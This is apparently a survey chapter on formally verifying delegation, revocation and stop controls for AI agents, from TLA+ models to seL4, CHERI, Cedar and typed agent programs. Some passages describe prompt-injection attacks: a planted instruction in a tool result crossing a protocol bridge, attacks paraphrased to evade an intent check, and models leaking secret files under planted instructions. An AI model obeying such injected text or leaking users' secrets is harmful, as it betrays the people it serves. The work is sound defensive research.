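The first line names everything that can change. `grants` is the gateway's list of agents that may issue refunds. `epoch` is the current epoch at the manager's server, and `fence` is the epoch the gateway currently accepts. `msgs` holds the messages in transit, and `effects` records the refunds the gateway has accepted. At the start, A and C are on the list under epoch 1, and there are no messages or refunds. The symbol `/\` means "and", and `[to |-> "A", ep |-> 1]` is a record with two fields, the holder and the epoch.

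```
Delegate(x, y) ==
  /\ \E g \in grants :
       /\ g.to = x
       /\ msgs' = msgs \cup {[kind |-> "grant", to |-> y, ep |-> g.ep]}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<grants, epoch, fence, effects>>

Deliver(m) ==
  /\ m.kind = "grant"
  /\ msgs'   = msgs \ {m}
  /\ grants' = grants \cup {[to |-> m.to, ep |-> m.ep]}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<epoch, fence, effects>>
```

A prime marks the value of a variable after the step, so `msgs'` is the new set of messages. `Delegate` is possible only if the gateway's list contains a grant g that belongs to x (`\E` means "there exists"). It puts a message for y in transit, with the epoch copied from x's grant. The gateway's list stays the same until `Deliver` takes the message out of transit and adds y. `UNCHANGED` names the variables that a step does not change.

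```
Use(g) ==
  /\ effects' = effects \cup {[by |-> g.to, ep |-> g.ep, at |-> fence]}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<grants, epoch, fence, msgs>>

Revoke ==
  /\ epoch  = 1
  /\ epoch' = 2
  /\ msgs'  = msgs \cup {[kind |-> "revoke", ep |-> 2]}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<grants, fence, effects>>

Fence(m) ==
  /\ m.kind  = "revoke"
  /\ msgs'   = msgs \ {m}
  /\ fence'  = m.ep
  /\ grants' = {}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<epoch, effects>>
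```

`Use` accepts a refund and records the agent, the epoch of its grant and the fence at that moment. Because `effects` is a set, a second identical refund adds nothing, which keeps the model finite. `Revoke` can happen only once. It moves the manager's server to epoch 2 and sends the gateway a notice. When the notice arrives, `Fence` raises the gateway's fence and carries out the cascade, which deletes the whole list because every grant in this model descends from A's.

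```
Next ==
  \/ \E p \in Pairs  : Delegate(p[1], p[2])
  \/ \E m \in msgs   : Deliver(m) \/ Fence(m)
  \/ \E g \in grants : Use(g)
  \/ Revoke

NoStaleRefund == \A e \in effects : e.ep = e.at
```

`Next` allows any one of these steps at a time, in any order (`\/` means "or"). The constant `Pairs` lists who may delegate to whom, and here it contains only the pair C and D. The last line is the invariant, which requires the epoch of the grant behind every accepted refund to equal the fence at the moment of acceptance. The gateway may therefore pay on an epoch 1 grant before the fence rises but not afterwards.

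### A delegation that arrives after the cascade

This specification breaks its invariant in five steps, and no shorter run does.

| Step | What happens | Gateway's list | In transit | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A, C | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 | C delegates to D | A, C | D's grant | 1 |
| 2 | The manager revokes A's grant | A, C | D's grant, revocation notice | 1 |
| 3 | The gateway receives the notice and runs the cascade | Nobody | D's grant | 2 |
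| 4 | D's grant arrives | D | Nothing | 2 |
| 5 | The gateway accepts a refund from D | D | Nothing | 2 |

The cascade in step 3 deletes every descendant on the gateway's list, but D is not added until step 4, with authority that the manager has already withdrawn. The refund in step 5 has epoch 1 and fence 2, so it violates `NoStaleRefund`.

Running the cascade again a minute later would remove D, but D could issue refunds in the meantime. A better repair is to compare epochs when a delegation arrives, by changing one line of `Deliver`:

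```
  /\ grants' = IF m.ep = fence
               THEN grants \cup {[to |-> m.to, ep |-> m.ep]}
               ELSE grants
```

In step 4, the message now has epoch 1 while the fence is at 2, so the gateway discards it. The gateway does not need to track which delegations were in transit, or how many.

### Fairness and partitions

A gateway that never processed the revocation notice would also satisfy the invariant, because the fence would stay at 1. The specification therefore needs a liveness property as well. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, include liveness properties among the 31 that they define for agents that divide up tasks. For the shop, the property is that a revocation eventually reaches the gateway:

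```
Completes == (epoch = 2) ~> (fence = 2)
```

The arrow, read "leads to", means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true then or later. `Next` alone does not guarantee this, because it only determines which steps may happen. A run could stop just after `Revoke`, since TLA+ allows steps that change nothing. A could also keep receiving refunds forever while the notice stayed pending.

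A fairness condition rules out such runs. Weak fairness on `Fence` requires the step to happen eventually if it remains possible from some point on. The notice stays in `msgs` until the gateway handles it, so `Fence` remains possible and must eventually happen, and `Completes` then holds.

This argument fails if the network partitions. Suppose the model also has a variable for the link to the gateway, and `Fence` is possible only while the link is up. If the link fails just after the revocation and never recovers, `Fence` is never possible again, so weak fairness does not require it to happen and `Completes` fails. If the link keeps failing and recovering, weak fairness is still not enough, because `Fence` never stays possible permanently. Strong fairness, which requires a step to happen if it becomes possible infinitely often, would be enough. Either way, the designer assumes something about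 the network that the protocol cannot enforce.

`NoStaleRefund` holds throughout the partition, even though the gateway keeps paying on epoch 1 after the manager revokes it. To limit those payments, the shop needs an expiry time or another of the bounds described earlier. `Completes` is also weaker than quiescence, since the fence can rise while old messages are still in transit.

### From a bounded search to a proof

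The repaired specification has 64 reachable states. If C may delegate to n workers instead of one, the number rises to 8·6ⁿ + 4·4ⁿ, which is about 488 million for ten workers. Many design errors, including this race, appear in small models, but some may appear only in larger ones.

A model limits the number of events as well as the number of agents. Suppose the manager could authorise A again under epoch 2 and later revoke that grant too. The notices for epochs 2 and 3 might then arrive in the wrong order, and `Fence` would set the gateway to 3 and then back to 2. A grant from epoch 2 that was still in transit would pass the check on arrival. A model with a single revocation cannot reveal this error, however many workers it has. Even with a second revocation, `NoStaleRefund` would not detect it, because it compares each refund with the current fence rather than the highest fence the gateway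 has reached. The designer would have to prevent the fence from moving backwards and record the highest fence with each refund.

An inductive invariant, which every step must preserve from any state that satisfies it, can remove the bound on the number of agents. `NoStaleRefund` does not pass this test by itself. Consider a state in which D is on the list under epoch 1, the fence is at 2 and nobody has received a refund. The invariant holds there, but D's next refund breaks it. The repaired system never reaches that state, but the induction cannot assume so without another condition:

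```
\A g \in grants : g.ep = fence
```

The two conditions together are inductive, because both hold at the start and every action preserves them. `Delegate` and `Revoke` do not change the list, the fence or the refunds. `Deliver` adds a grant only if its epoch matches the fence, and `Fence` empties the list. `Use` records the epoch of a grant on the list, which equals the fence. None of this depends on how many agents there are or who may delegate to whom, so the proof covers any number of agents and any delegation rules. It still covers only one revocation, because the specification allows only one.

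### Testing whether an invariant can fail

An invariant can also hold vacuously, because nothing relevant ever happens. If `Init` left the gateway's list empty by mistake, no agent could delegate or receive a refund. TLC would search three states and find no violation of `NoStaleRefund`.

One way to detect this is to delete a guard that the invariant should depend on and rerun the search. Deleting the epoch check from `Deliver` brings back the five-step counterexample, so the invariant can fail and the check prevents that. With an empty initial list, deleting the check would make no difference, and the designer should find out why. The guard might be redundant, or the model might omit the situation it was written for.

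### Khan's external gate

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, applies these techniques to a gate that each of an agent's external actions must pass through before it happens. Khan built the gate after finding that the pause, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably stop actions. Each action belongs to a run, which is one execution of an agent, and has a key that stays the same if the agent repeats the action. The gate holds any action that needs approval until someone approves or rejects it. It never releases a rejected action or releases the same action twice, and it refuses every later action from a cancelled run.

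TLC found no violation in any of three configurations. The smallest, with two runs and two keys, had 729 states. The largest had 74,805,201 and took about 29 minutes to check on 16 threads. To save memory, TLC identifies states by short fingerprints, so it can treat a new state as already visited if the fingerprints match. It estimated the probability of such a collision in the largest search at 0.18 per cent.

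Khan then removed the bound with an inductive invariant of three conditions: no action is both released and rejected, a pending action has no decision yet, and a closed run keeps no record of its individual actions. Khan added the third condition so that the induction would work when a run closes, much as the refund proof needs its extra condition on the gateway's list. TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, verified all 68 proof obligations. The gate checks whether a run is closed before it looks up the action, so a late action from a closed run fails for the same reason as D's late delegation.

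The deployed gate is a Rust program. Khan used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove the four rules for an abstract model whose transitions mirror the program line by line. The proof does not establish that the program refines the model. Khan therefore ran the program and an executable copy of the model on the same 12 million random operations, and their decisions and states always agreed. This gives 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on fewer than about one in four million operations of the kind tested. A separate test of all 14,580 transitions of the smallest configuration also found no disagreement.

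The work exposed two defects that ordinary testing had missed, and Khan corrected both. Randomised tests showed that an agent could get a held action released twice by resubmitting it without the approval requirement. Model checking showed that a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after the gate had released it.

Khan also introduced five faults into the gate to confirm that the comparison tests could fail. The exhaustive comparison caught four. The fifth, a weakened cancellation check, mattered only when a decision and a cancellation happened at the same time. Loom, a tool that explores the possible interleavings of threads in Rust code, caught it. A check can therefore appear redundant in a sequential test and still be necessary.

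The proofs do not cover liveness, because a held action may wait indefinitely for a person to decide. They also assume complete mediation, although Khan shows how operating-system controls can block many routes around the gate.

### SentinelAgent's seven properties

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a system in which a central service, with no language model that takes instructions, checks and signs every delegation. Patil states seven properties for the resulting chains. Six have exact definitions:

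- A delegate's scope is never wider than its delegator's.
- Every delegation keeps the policy rules attached to the original request.
- An auditor can trace any action back to the person who authorised it.
- After a violation, the number of further unauthorised actions is limited.
- Agents call only the operations listed for their scope.
- Agents return only the types of output listed for their scope.

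TLC checked these six properties in two configurations, with 368,509 and 2,744,789 states, and found no violation. The result applies to the design, not to the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code. Some of the properties follow almost directly from a single guard. For example, the service refuses to sign a delegation whose scope exceeds the parent's, so a violation of that property would have been surprising. Patil accordingly describes the properties as holding "by construction".

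When the service revokes a delegation, it marks that delegation and all its descendants. The shop's gateway failed at this step because D's grant was not yet on its list. SentinelAgent should avoid this race if its central service issues, records and revokes delegations one at a time, because every signed delegation will then be on record when the service marks the descendants.

The limit on an agent's actions after revocation depends on the tool's risk level. An agent must ask the service before every call to a high-risk tool, such as one that deletes records, so it cannot call one after revocation. For medium-risk tools, the agent checks at regular intervals and can continue until the next check. For low-risk tools, the service relies on later audits, so there is no limit.

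The seventh property is that each subtask still serves the user's original intent. Patil left it out of the TLA+ model because a classifier decides whether it holds. The classifier's detection rate varied greatly between tests.

| Intent check | Test set | Malicious requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf classifier | Government delegation text | 1.7% |
| Classifier trained further on 190 examples | Cross-validation on those examples | 88.3% |
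| Off-the-shelf classifier with keyword filter | 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark | 13.3% |
| Intent check on its own | 23 attacks paraphrased to evade it | 13% |

Patil also reports 88.3 per cent for the retrained classifier on the 150 benchmark attacks. No whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure probably comes from the cross-validation. Used alone, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless requests.

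The complete system blocked all 150 attacks and allowed all 366 harmless requests. However, Patil wrote the benchmark and designed each type of attack so that at least one check could catch it. Patil acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted operation, produced a permitted type of output and had an innocent description. In the shop, a $400 refund to a thief, described as a return for order 7114, would meet all three conditions. Checking the 2.7 million states provides no evidence about such a refund, because the model does not represent intent.

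### Protocols connected by a bridge

Zheng and Zhang looked for flaws in the published agent protocols themselves. They extracted requirements from the specifications, turned them into TLA+ models and checked each invariant separately, because TLC normally stops at the first violation. Two of their invariants concern delegation and revocation. One requires that whatever one agent delegates to another be among the first agent's original capabilities:

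delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A].

The other requires that a closed session's credentials be revoked.

The first invariant may be stricter than the shop wants. If C's original capabilities are only those it had before anyone delegated to it, C breaks the invariant by passing A's refund permission to D, even though A allowed this. Zheng and Zhang seem to intend this reading, since they describe the attack as an agent passing on a capability it received. A counterexample to an invariant is a security flaw only if the invariant matches what the system's owner wants.

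Zheng and Zhang allow for this problem by separating requirements that a protocol states from those they added themselves. For instance, A2A does not restrict the scope of delegation, so they classify its failure as a design gap rather than a breach of the standard. They also label a counterexample "model-fail" if it results from an unsupported assumption in the model.

They then built five models in which protocols share a bridge, a component that passes messages from one to another. TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants. In one pattern, a tool the agent calls through MCP returns text containing a planted instruction. The bridge passes the text to the A2A side, where an agent delegates more than it should. In another, an action that requires user consent under one protocol goes through a second protocol that has no consent step. The worst results came from tool servers that forward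 requests to other tool servers, for which all five invariants failed.

The models contain two or three agents and two capabilities. A single run that breaks an invariant is enough to refute it, so the small size does not weaken the 20 counterexamples. The only invariant that held, on isolation between domains in a federated system, might still fail in a larger model. More seriously, Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full traces until they finish disclosing the findings to the affected developers, so outside readers cannot yet judge how many of the 20 counterexamples depend on modelling choices.

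A later study, *A2ABreak* (2026), supports the general finding for A2A. It reports eleven vulnerabilities that exist even when every implementation follows the protocol, and attributes them partly to the fact that the protocol leaves the origin of delegations and the scope of credentials to implementers. It proposes several mitigations and formally verifies three of them.

### Checking the cryptography

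The refund specification assumes that messages in transit are genuine. `Delegate` copies the epoch from C's own grant, so C cannot write 2 where it should write 1. If C could forge the epoch this way, the gateway would accept D's grant after the revocation, and `NoStaleRefund` would still hold because the forged epoch would match the fence.

Symbolic protocol analysers, such as ProVerif and Tamarin, can test an assumption like this. They treat the cryptography as perfect and usually assume a Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read, block, change, replay and invent messages but cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key. They then check whether the attacker can learn a secret or impersonate someone. Unlike TLC, these tools can cover any number of sessions, although the analysis may never finish.

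*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an analysis of AITH, an agent delegation protocol that Chen proposed in 2026. Tamarin verified all five of the protocol's security theorems against a Dolev-Yao attacker. AITH also sends revocations, which should take effect within one second. Symbolic models normally represent the order of events without measuring seconds, and a Dolev-Yao attacker can block any message, so the one-second limit needs separate evidence and an assumption that the network is working.

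Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a protocol in which a central registry, the Provider, controls which agents may contact one another:

1. The sender asks the Provider for permission to contact the receiver. If the policy of the receiver's owner allows it, the Provider returns one of the receiver's one-time public keys.
2. The sender combines this key with its own secret key, and the receiver combines the matching one-time secret with the sender's public key. Both calculations give the same shared key, which nobody can feasibly compute without one of the secrets.
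3. The receiver uses the shared key to encrypt a token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the sender's public key.
4. The sender attaches the token to each request. The receiver checks that the token belongs to this sender, has not expired and has requests left.

For this protocol, secrecy would mean that the attacker never learns the token. Authentication would mean that the receiver issues a token for a sender only if that sender actually requested it. *SAGA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, claims "formal security guarantees" for the mechanism in its abstract on the conference website. In the 2025 version, Syros and colleagues also tested eight kinds of malicious agent. The protocol rejected seven, but the eighth had a valid token and could continue until the token expired or reached its request limit.

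Proving secrecy and authentication does not show that revocation works. An owner can block a sender by changing the policy at the Provider, which then refuses to hand out new one-time keys. Syros and colleagues write that removing a sender from the policy also ends the use of its existing token. But the Provider takes no part in step 4, and none of the receiver's three checks in that step uses the policy. Unless the receiver also discards the token, a blocked sender could apparently keep using it until it expired or ran out. Checking a TLA+ model with the policy change and the token check as separate actions would show whether this can happen.

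## Proving properties of the code that enforces authority

A TLA+ model of SAGA could show whether the design lets a blocked sender keep using its token, but not whether a receiver's program follows the design. Checking the program requires connecting the model to the code. The longest record of such attempts comes from operating systems that control access through capabilities.

### EROS: a proof about a design

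EROS is a research operating system in which programs reach files, devices and one another only through capabilities. Its kernel, the privileged core of the system, is small, at less than 64 kilobytes according to Shapiro's *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*.

The designers of EROS wanted to guarantee confinement, which means a program can pass information out only through channels its user has approved. Revocation cannot remove a customer list that D has already copied into its memory. If D ran confined on the shop's own machine, it could keep the copy but not send it to anyone.

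In *The EROS Constructor*, Shapiro (2005) describes the constructor as EROS's basic mechanism for creating processes. A constructor holds a program and its initial capabilities. In another message, *confinement with endogenous verification* (2005), Shapiro explains that when the system creates a program, it can compute whether that program will be confined. For the program to be confined, each initial capability must give no way to write anything, lead to another constructor whose programs are confined, or have the user's approval.

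An ordinary read-only capability would not pass the first test, because a program that may only read a folder could find a second capability inside it that allows writing. EROS therefore has weak capabilities. According to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002), any capability a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the restriction extends to everything the program can reach that way.

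Shapiro and Weber proved that these checks are enough in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). They modelled what each kernel operation can change, used the initial capabilities to derive an upper bound on what a program could ever modify, and showed that no sequence of operations exceeds that bound. The proof covers a class of capability designs that includes EROS, but not the kernel's code, so a programming error there could still let D send the list out.

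### How seL4 revokes a capability

seL4 is a kernel whose proofs do reach the code. Programs never hold its capabilities directly. The kernel stores them in numbered slots, and a program names a slot when it makes a request. To track where capabilities came from, the kernel maintains a capability derivation tree. The revoke operation deletes every capability below a chosen one in the tree and leaves the chosen one in place.

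Suppose all the shop's agents ran on one seL4 machine and reached the gateway through an endpoint, which is seL4's message channel. The manager could make two versions of the endpoint capability, one carrying the number 1 and the other the number 2, and give a copy of the first to A and a copy of the second to B. The kernel attaches this number, called a badge, to every message. C cannot change it, so the gateway can tell whether C is acting on A's grant or B's.

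If the manager revokes the badge 1 capability, the kernel deletes A's copy and every copy that A, C or D made from it. C keeps its copy of badge 2, as the shop's policy requires. If C also gave D a copy of badge 2, D keeps that copy too. An agent with two grantors holds two capabilities. Each capability has one parent in the tree, so a simple cascade down the tree deletes the right copies.

However, the tree does not record every act of delegation. When A copies its badge 1 capability to C, and C copies that to D, the kernel places all three copies side by side under the manager's capability. The manager can remove all of them at once, but C cannot use revoke to take back D's copy alone. To do so, C would need a forwarder, or the manager would have to set up a separate channel.

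A capability can have any number of descendants, so deleting them all may take a long time. seL4 normally disables interrupts while the kernel runs, so a long revocation would delay everything else on the machine. The kernel therefore deletes one capability at a time and checks for waiting interrupts between deletions. If it finds one, it leaves the tree in a consistent state, handles the interrupt and restarts the revocation later. Other programs can run in the meantime, and D can use or copy its capability until the kernel deletes it. New copies join the same part of the tree, so the restarted revocation deletes them too. The manager can rely on the revocation only once the call has returned successfully.

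Deleting the capability also does not withdraw a message that D has already queued at the endpoint. seL4 has a separate operation that cancels waiting messages with a given badge. The manager needs both operations to prevent a late refund, and even both may be too late if the gateway has already received the request.

### The refinement proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification. The proof goes through an intermediate specification derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. For each pair of neighbouring levels, they defined a relation R between abstract states a and concrete states c, and proved that

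if R(a, c) and c → c′, then there is an a′ such that a → a′ and R(a′, c′).

Every step of the lower level therefore has a matching step at the higher one. By induction, the same is true of every run.

The derivation tree shows what such a relation must contain. In the abstract specification, the tree is a map from each slot to its parent. The C code stores it as a linked list in which a capability's descendants come directly after it. When the code deletes a capability, it changes the pointers in two neighbouring entries. The proof must show that the new list still represents the specification's tree, including when an interrupt stops a revocation halfway.

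The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, roughly 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and libraries the team built. The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after months of ordinary use and testing had revealed 16.

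Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of processor caches were correct. A later proof compared the compiled machine code with the C semantics for one processor family, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct for those processors.

### What the integrity theorem says about delegation

Refinement shows that the kernel follows its specification, but not that the specification keeps agents within their authority. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011) proved that the specification enforces one such property, integrity, and used the refinement proof to extend the result to the C code.

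An analyst first divides the system into subjects and writes a policy P, a fixed graph of what each subject may do to the others. For a subject s and a kernel step from state σ to σ′ on its behalf, the theorem has roughly this form:

if P is well-formed for s and the capabilities in σ are within P, then the step changes only what P lets s change, and the capabilities in σ′ are still within P.

The second half of the conclusion, authority confinement, allows the argument to be repeated for the next step, so untrusted subjects cannot exceed the policy, however many steps they take.

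Everything depends on the word "well-formed". An endpoint can carry capabilities as well as data if the sender has a right called Grant. The theorem requires that

(s, Grant, e) ∈ P and (r, Receive, e) ∈ P imply (s, Control, r) ∈ P and (r, Control, s) ∈ P.

If s can send capabilities over endpoint e and r can receive them, the policy must treat s and r as controlling each other completely. But a well-formed policy lets an untrusted subject control only itself, so both conditions can hold only if s and r are the same subject. An endpoint that can pass capabilities therefore cannot connect two subjects that the theorem keeps apart.

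This rules out how the shop normally works. If A can pass its refund capability to C at run time, the analyst must put A and C into one subject. The theorem then limits what the pair can do to the rest of the system, but it does not cover what C can do to A or whether A's revocation stops C. If the analyst puts all four agents into one subject, the theorem covers only the boundary between them and the rest of the system.

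The restriction is justified because the policy is fixed in advance, and a program that can send arbitrary capabilities can send one that gives away control of its own memory. The shop could keep its agents separate by giving them channels without Grant and routing every delegation through a trusted manager process. A would ask the manager to give C a capability, and the manager would decide. The theorem does not cover the manager's own steps, but it would apply to the agents between reconfigurations, with a new policy each time. The shop would then need a separate proof of the manager's code, which would contain the delegation rules.

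### Proving a forwarder correct against unknown code

That manager, like most authority-handling code, would probably use a few standard patterns. The revocable forwarder is one of the simplest. In pseudocode, C creates it like this:

```
makeForwarder(target):
    enabled = true
    forward(request):
        if enabled then target(request) else refuse
    revoke():
        enabled = false
    return forward, revoke
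```

C gives D `forward` and keeps `revoke`. After C revokes access, a chain of references still leads from D to the target, so an analysis of references alone cannot rule out that D reaches the gateway. Ruling it out requires analysing the forwarder's behaviour too. Koepe reports a similar criticism by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, who showed that existing formal definitions of capability safety were not enough to verify applications.

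Verification is difficult because D can run any program. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) addresses this with OCPL, a program logic that distinguishes values that are safe to share with unknown code from values that are not. A function is safe to share if calling it in any way, any number of times, preserves the invariants that the trusted code relies on. A general theorem about the programming language shows that unknown code that starts with only safe values cannot break those invariants.

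For the forwarder, the invariant could be that `enabled` never returns to true once it is false. Sharing the variable with D would be unsafe because D could set it back, but sharing the function `forward` is safe because it only reads the variable. A proof about these few lines holds for every program D might run. Swasey and colleagues checked their logic in Coq, along with specifications for the revocable forwarder (under the name "caretaker"), for sealed values that only a matching key can open, and for membranes.

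A membrane can revoke references that D obtains through a forwarder, which a simple forwarder cannot do. Suppose the gateway answers a request with a receipt object that itself accepts refund requests. A simple forwarder passes the receipt to D, giving D a direct route to the gateway that C's `revoke` does not affect. A membrane wraps every reference that crosses it in another forwarder, and one switch disables them all. *Capability confinement by membranes* (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) proposes building membranes into the programming language, because static analysis alone may be unable to establish confinement, and gives precise semantics for an extended subset of the language Oz.

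Concurrency causes a different problem. D's call may find `enabled` true and then pause while C calls `revoke`. After `revoke` returns, D's call continues to the target. The invariant still holds, since the variable never goes back to true, but the refund goes through after the revocation. If both functions must hold the same lock, `revoke` waits for the call in progress, and no call can reach the target after `revoke` returns. A forwarder's specification should therefore state what happens to calls that overlap with a revocation. Koepe mentions a 2010 thesis by Murray that models such patterns in CSP, a language for describing concurrent processes, and automatically checks whether they have the required properties.

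### Revocation in hardware: CHERI and Capstone

The language-based proofs assume that programs can read and write memory only in ways the language's rules allow. In C, a faulty array index can break this assumption. CHERI is a processor design that replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, which contain the bounds of a memory region and the operations permitted on it. A hidden tag marks each capability in memory, so a program cannot create one from ordinary numbers.

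On a CHERI processor, a program can derive a new capability only by narrowing an old one. *Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security* (Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, 2020) proves in Isabelle that running code cannot increase the authority it can reach unless control passes to another protected part of the system. The proof covers the complete instruction set of a CHERI research processor. It applies to the specification of the instructions, so a chip could still implement them wrongly.

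Narrowing does not provide revocation. *CAPSTONE* (Yu, Watt and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program can copy a CHERI capability as freely as an ordinary address, so whoever delegates one cannot be sure of getting it back. Redell thought it impractical to search all of memory for copies. CHERI's tags make the search easier, because hardware can distinguish capabilities from other data. When a program frees memory, two extensions, CHERIvoke and Cornucopia, hold the region back from reuse, sweep memory for capabilities that point into it and clear their tags. An old capability still works until the sweep finishes, but it reaches only the freed region, which no one else has received yet.

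A sweep of this kind revokes every grant of access to a region of memory. If A and B had both given C access to the same buffer, sweeping for that buffer would remove both grants. To withdraw only one, the shop would have to give each grant its own object in memory and sweep for that grant's object.

Capstone, a design proposed by Yu and colleagues, avoids the search by adding linear capabilities, which a program can move but not copy. The holder has exclusive access to the region. It can lend the capability to another program and reclaim it at any time, even if the borrower has passed it on, and the borrower loses access immediately. To protect any secrets the borrower left behind, the owner must overwrite the region before reading it.

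Yu and colleagues defined an abstract machine in which exclusive access and revocation hold trivially, and proved that Capstone refines it. They also built an emulator and ran six ways of isolating memory on it, including three kinds of protected enclave. Using a performance model, they estimated that the slowdown on standard benchmarks was within 50 per cent. They leave a full hardware implementation to future work, so there is no chip yet that the proof could apply to. Linear capabilities would also suit a shared agent poorly, because two workers could not hold the same one at once.

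### Cedar: a verified model beside tested code

The gateway itself might hand its decisions to a policy engine. Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for access policies, and Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, mention an Amazon service that uses it to control agents' tool calls. A rule for D could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"D", action == Action::"refund", resource)
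when { context.grantLive && context.amount <= 200 };
```

Cedar's developers wrote two versions of the engine. One is a short executable model in Lean, about which they prove theorems. The other is the production code, in the language Rust. The theorems about the model include these:

- The engine allows a request only if some `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.
- The order of the rules does not affect the decision.
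- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on valid data cannot cause errors such as comparing text with a number or reading an attribute that does not exist.

The third theorem matters for revocation because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. Suppose the shop had instead written a general `permit` rule and a `forbid` rule for revoked grants. If the gateway omitted the attribute that says whether a grant is live, the `forbid` rule would cause an error, Cedar would skip it and D's refund would go through. With the rule above, the same omission makes Cedar skip the `permit` rule and deny the refund. The shop should keep the condition in the `permit` rule and also run the validator.

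Cedar's proofs are about its Lean model, and differential testing connects that model to the Rust code. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, less exactly describes Cedar's evaluator as formally verified. In the differential tests, both versions evaluate randomly generated policies, data and requests, and any difference reveals an error in one of the two. Khan compared the stop gate with its model in much the same way. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, report that the proofs found four errors in the validator, while differential and other randomised testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

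Testing can miss a rare disagreement, but this approach takes far less work than refinement and lets the developers optimise the Rust code freely. For the shop, stale data is the larger gap. Cedar uses the value of `grantLive` that the gateway supplies, so if a revocation notice has not yet arrived, even a correct engine allows the refund.

### Tracked capabilities: checking the agent's own program

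Odersky and colleagues consider policies such as Cedar's too coarse for some purposes. A policy can let an agent read a secret file and use the network, but cannot easily forbid the secret from flowing to the network. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write a short program in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler checks the program before anything runs.

In this version of Scala, a function's type lists the capabilities it retains. A function that takes text and writes it to file f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The type `String -> String`, with no list, describes a pure function, which has no capabilities and so cannot write to a file or contact a server. TACIT wraps secret data in a container that lets the agent apply only pure functions to the contents, and the result stays in the container. For example, an agent could shorten a customer's complaint but could not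 email it.

The types also limit how long a capability lasts. A program requests access to a folder for one block of code and loses it when the block ends. If the block tries to return a function that would read the folder later, the function's type includes the folder's capability, so the compiler rejects the program. No copy of the capability can outlive the block, so no one has to search for copies. But the programmer decides in advance where the block ends. If the manager withdraws access while the block is running, the types don't stop the block from using the folder, so the gateway still has to check whether access has been withdrawn.

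#### What has a proof

The core type system has machine-checked soundness proofs. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends it so that a type can refer to a kind of capability instead of naming each one. This would let a designer exclude every network capability at once, for example. The extension's soundness proof, in Lean, covers types and effects.

These proofs are about small formal languages. TACIT also relies on Scala's safe mode, which bans features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode has not yet been proved to provide its promised guarantees. The compiler, library and runtime must be trusted, as must any library module that its programmer has marked as safe without a check. The type system does not check commands that run outside Scala.

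#### What the tests found

Odersky and colleagues gave two models access to a project with secret files and tried to make them reveal the contents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions and added 11 openly malicious requests, for a total of 131 trials per model. Neither model revealed any secrets with the protective container, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. When they moved the AgentDojo tasks to TACIT, TACIT blocked all but one of the attacks.

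Writing typed programs did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On simulated customer service, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, the one model tested solved 41.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent. At most 8 per cent of the customer-service programs needed another attempt after the compiler rejected them. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that the check took less than 15 per cent of compilation time for Scala's standard library.

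Delegation between agents exists only as a design, which Odersky and colleagues leave to future work to evaluate. An agent would give a sub-agent some of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject any sub-agent program that needed more. The sub-agent's code would have to go through a compiler that the delegator trusts, which the shop cannot ensure for D.

### Agent libOS: stated invariants and tests

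Agent libOS is a layer of Python software between agents and their tools that applies capability ideas at run time. It treats each agent as a process with its own capabilities. Zhang (2026) observes in *Agent libOS* that agents now acquire new skills, write their own tools and start child agents. The system's central rule is that such changes may expand what an agent can ask for, but must not expand the agent's authority over anything that already exists.

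Several details address failures described earlier. Delegation can preserve or narrow a permission but never widen it. The software checks authority again immediately before it sends a request to an outside service. When someone starts a new agent from a checkpoint, the software compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any since revoked, so an old backup cannot restore D's refund permission.

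Zhang writes the rules as logical formulas but supports them with tests rather than proofs. In 33 scripted tasks, the system carried out 119 effects, all authorised, and wrongly refused none. When the same tasks ran with a thin wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Zhang also removed individual protections. Without the rule that narrows a child's permissions, one of 120 effects was unauthorised, so the tests can detect that this protection is missing, but only through that one effect.

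The project also links 149 statements of its invariants to a suite of 8,903 tests. Zhang calls this a map of coverage, and it shows only that each statement has tests. In all 12 runs with a real model, the system stayed within its limits and completed the tasks, but the runs used only one model and four kinds of task.

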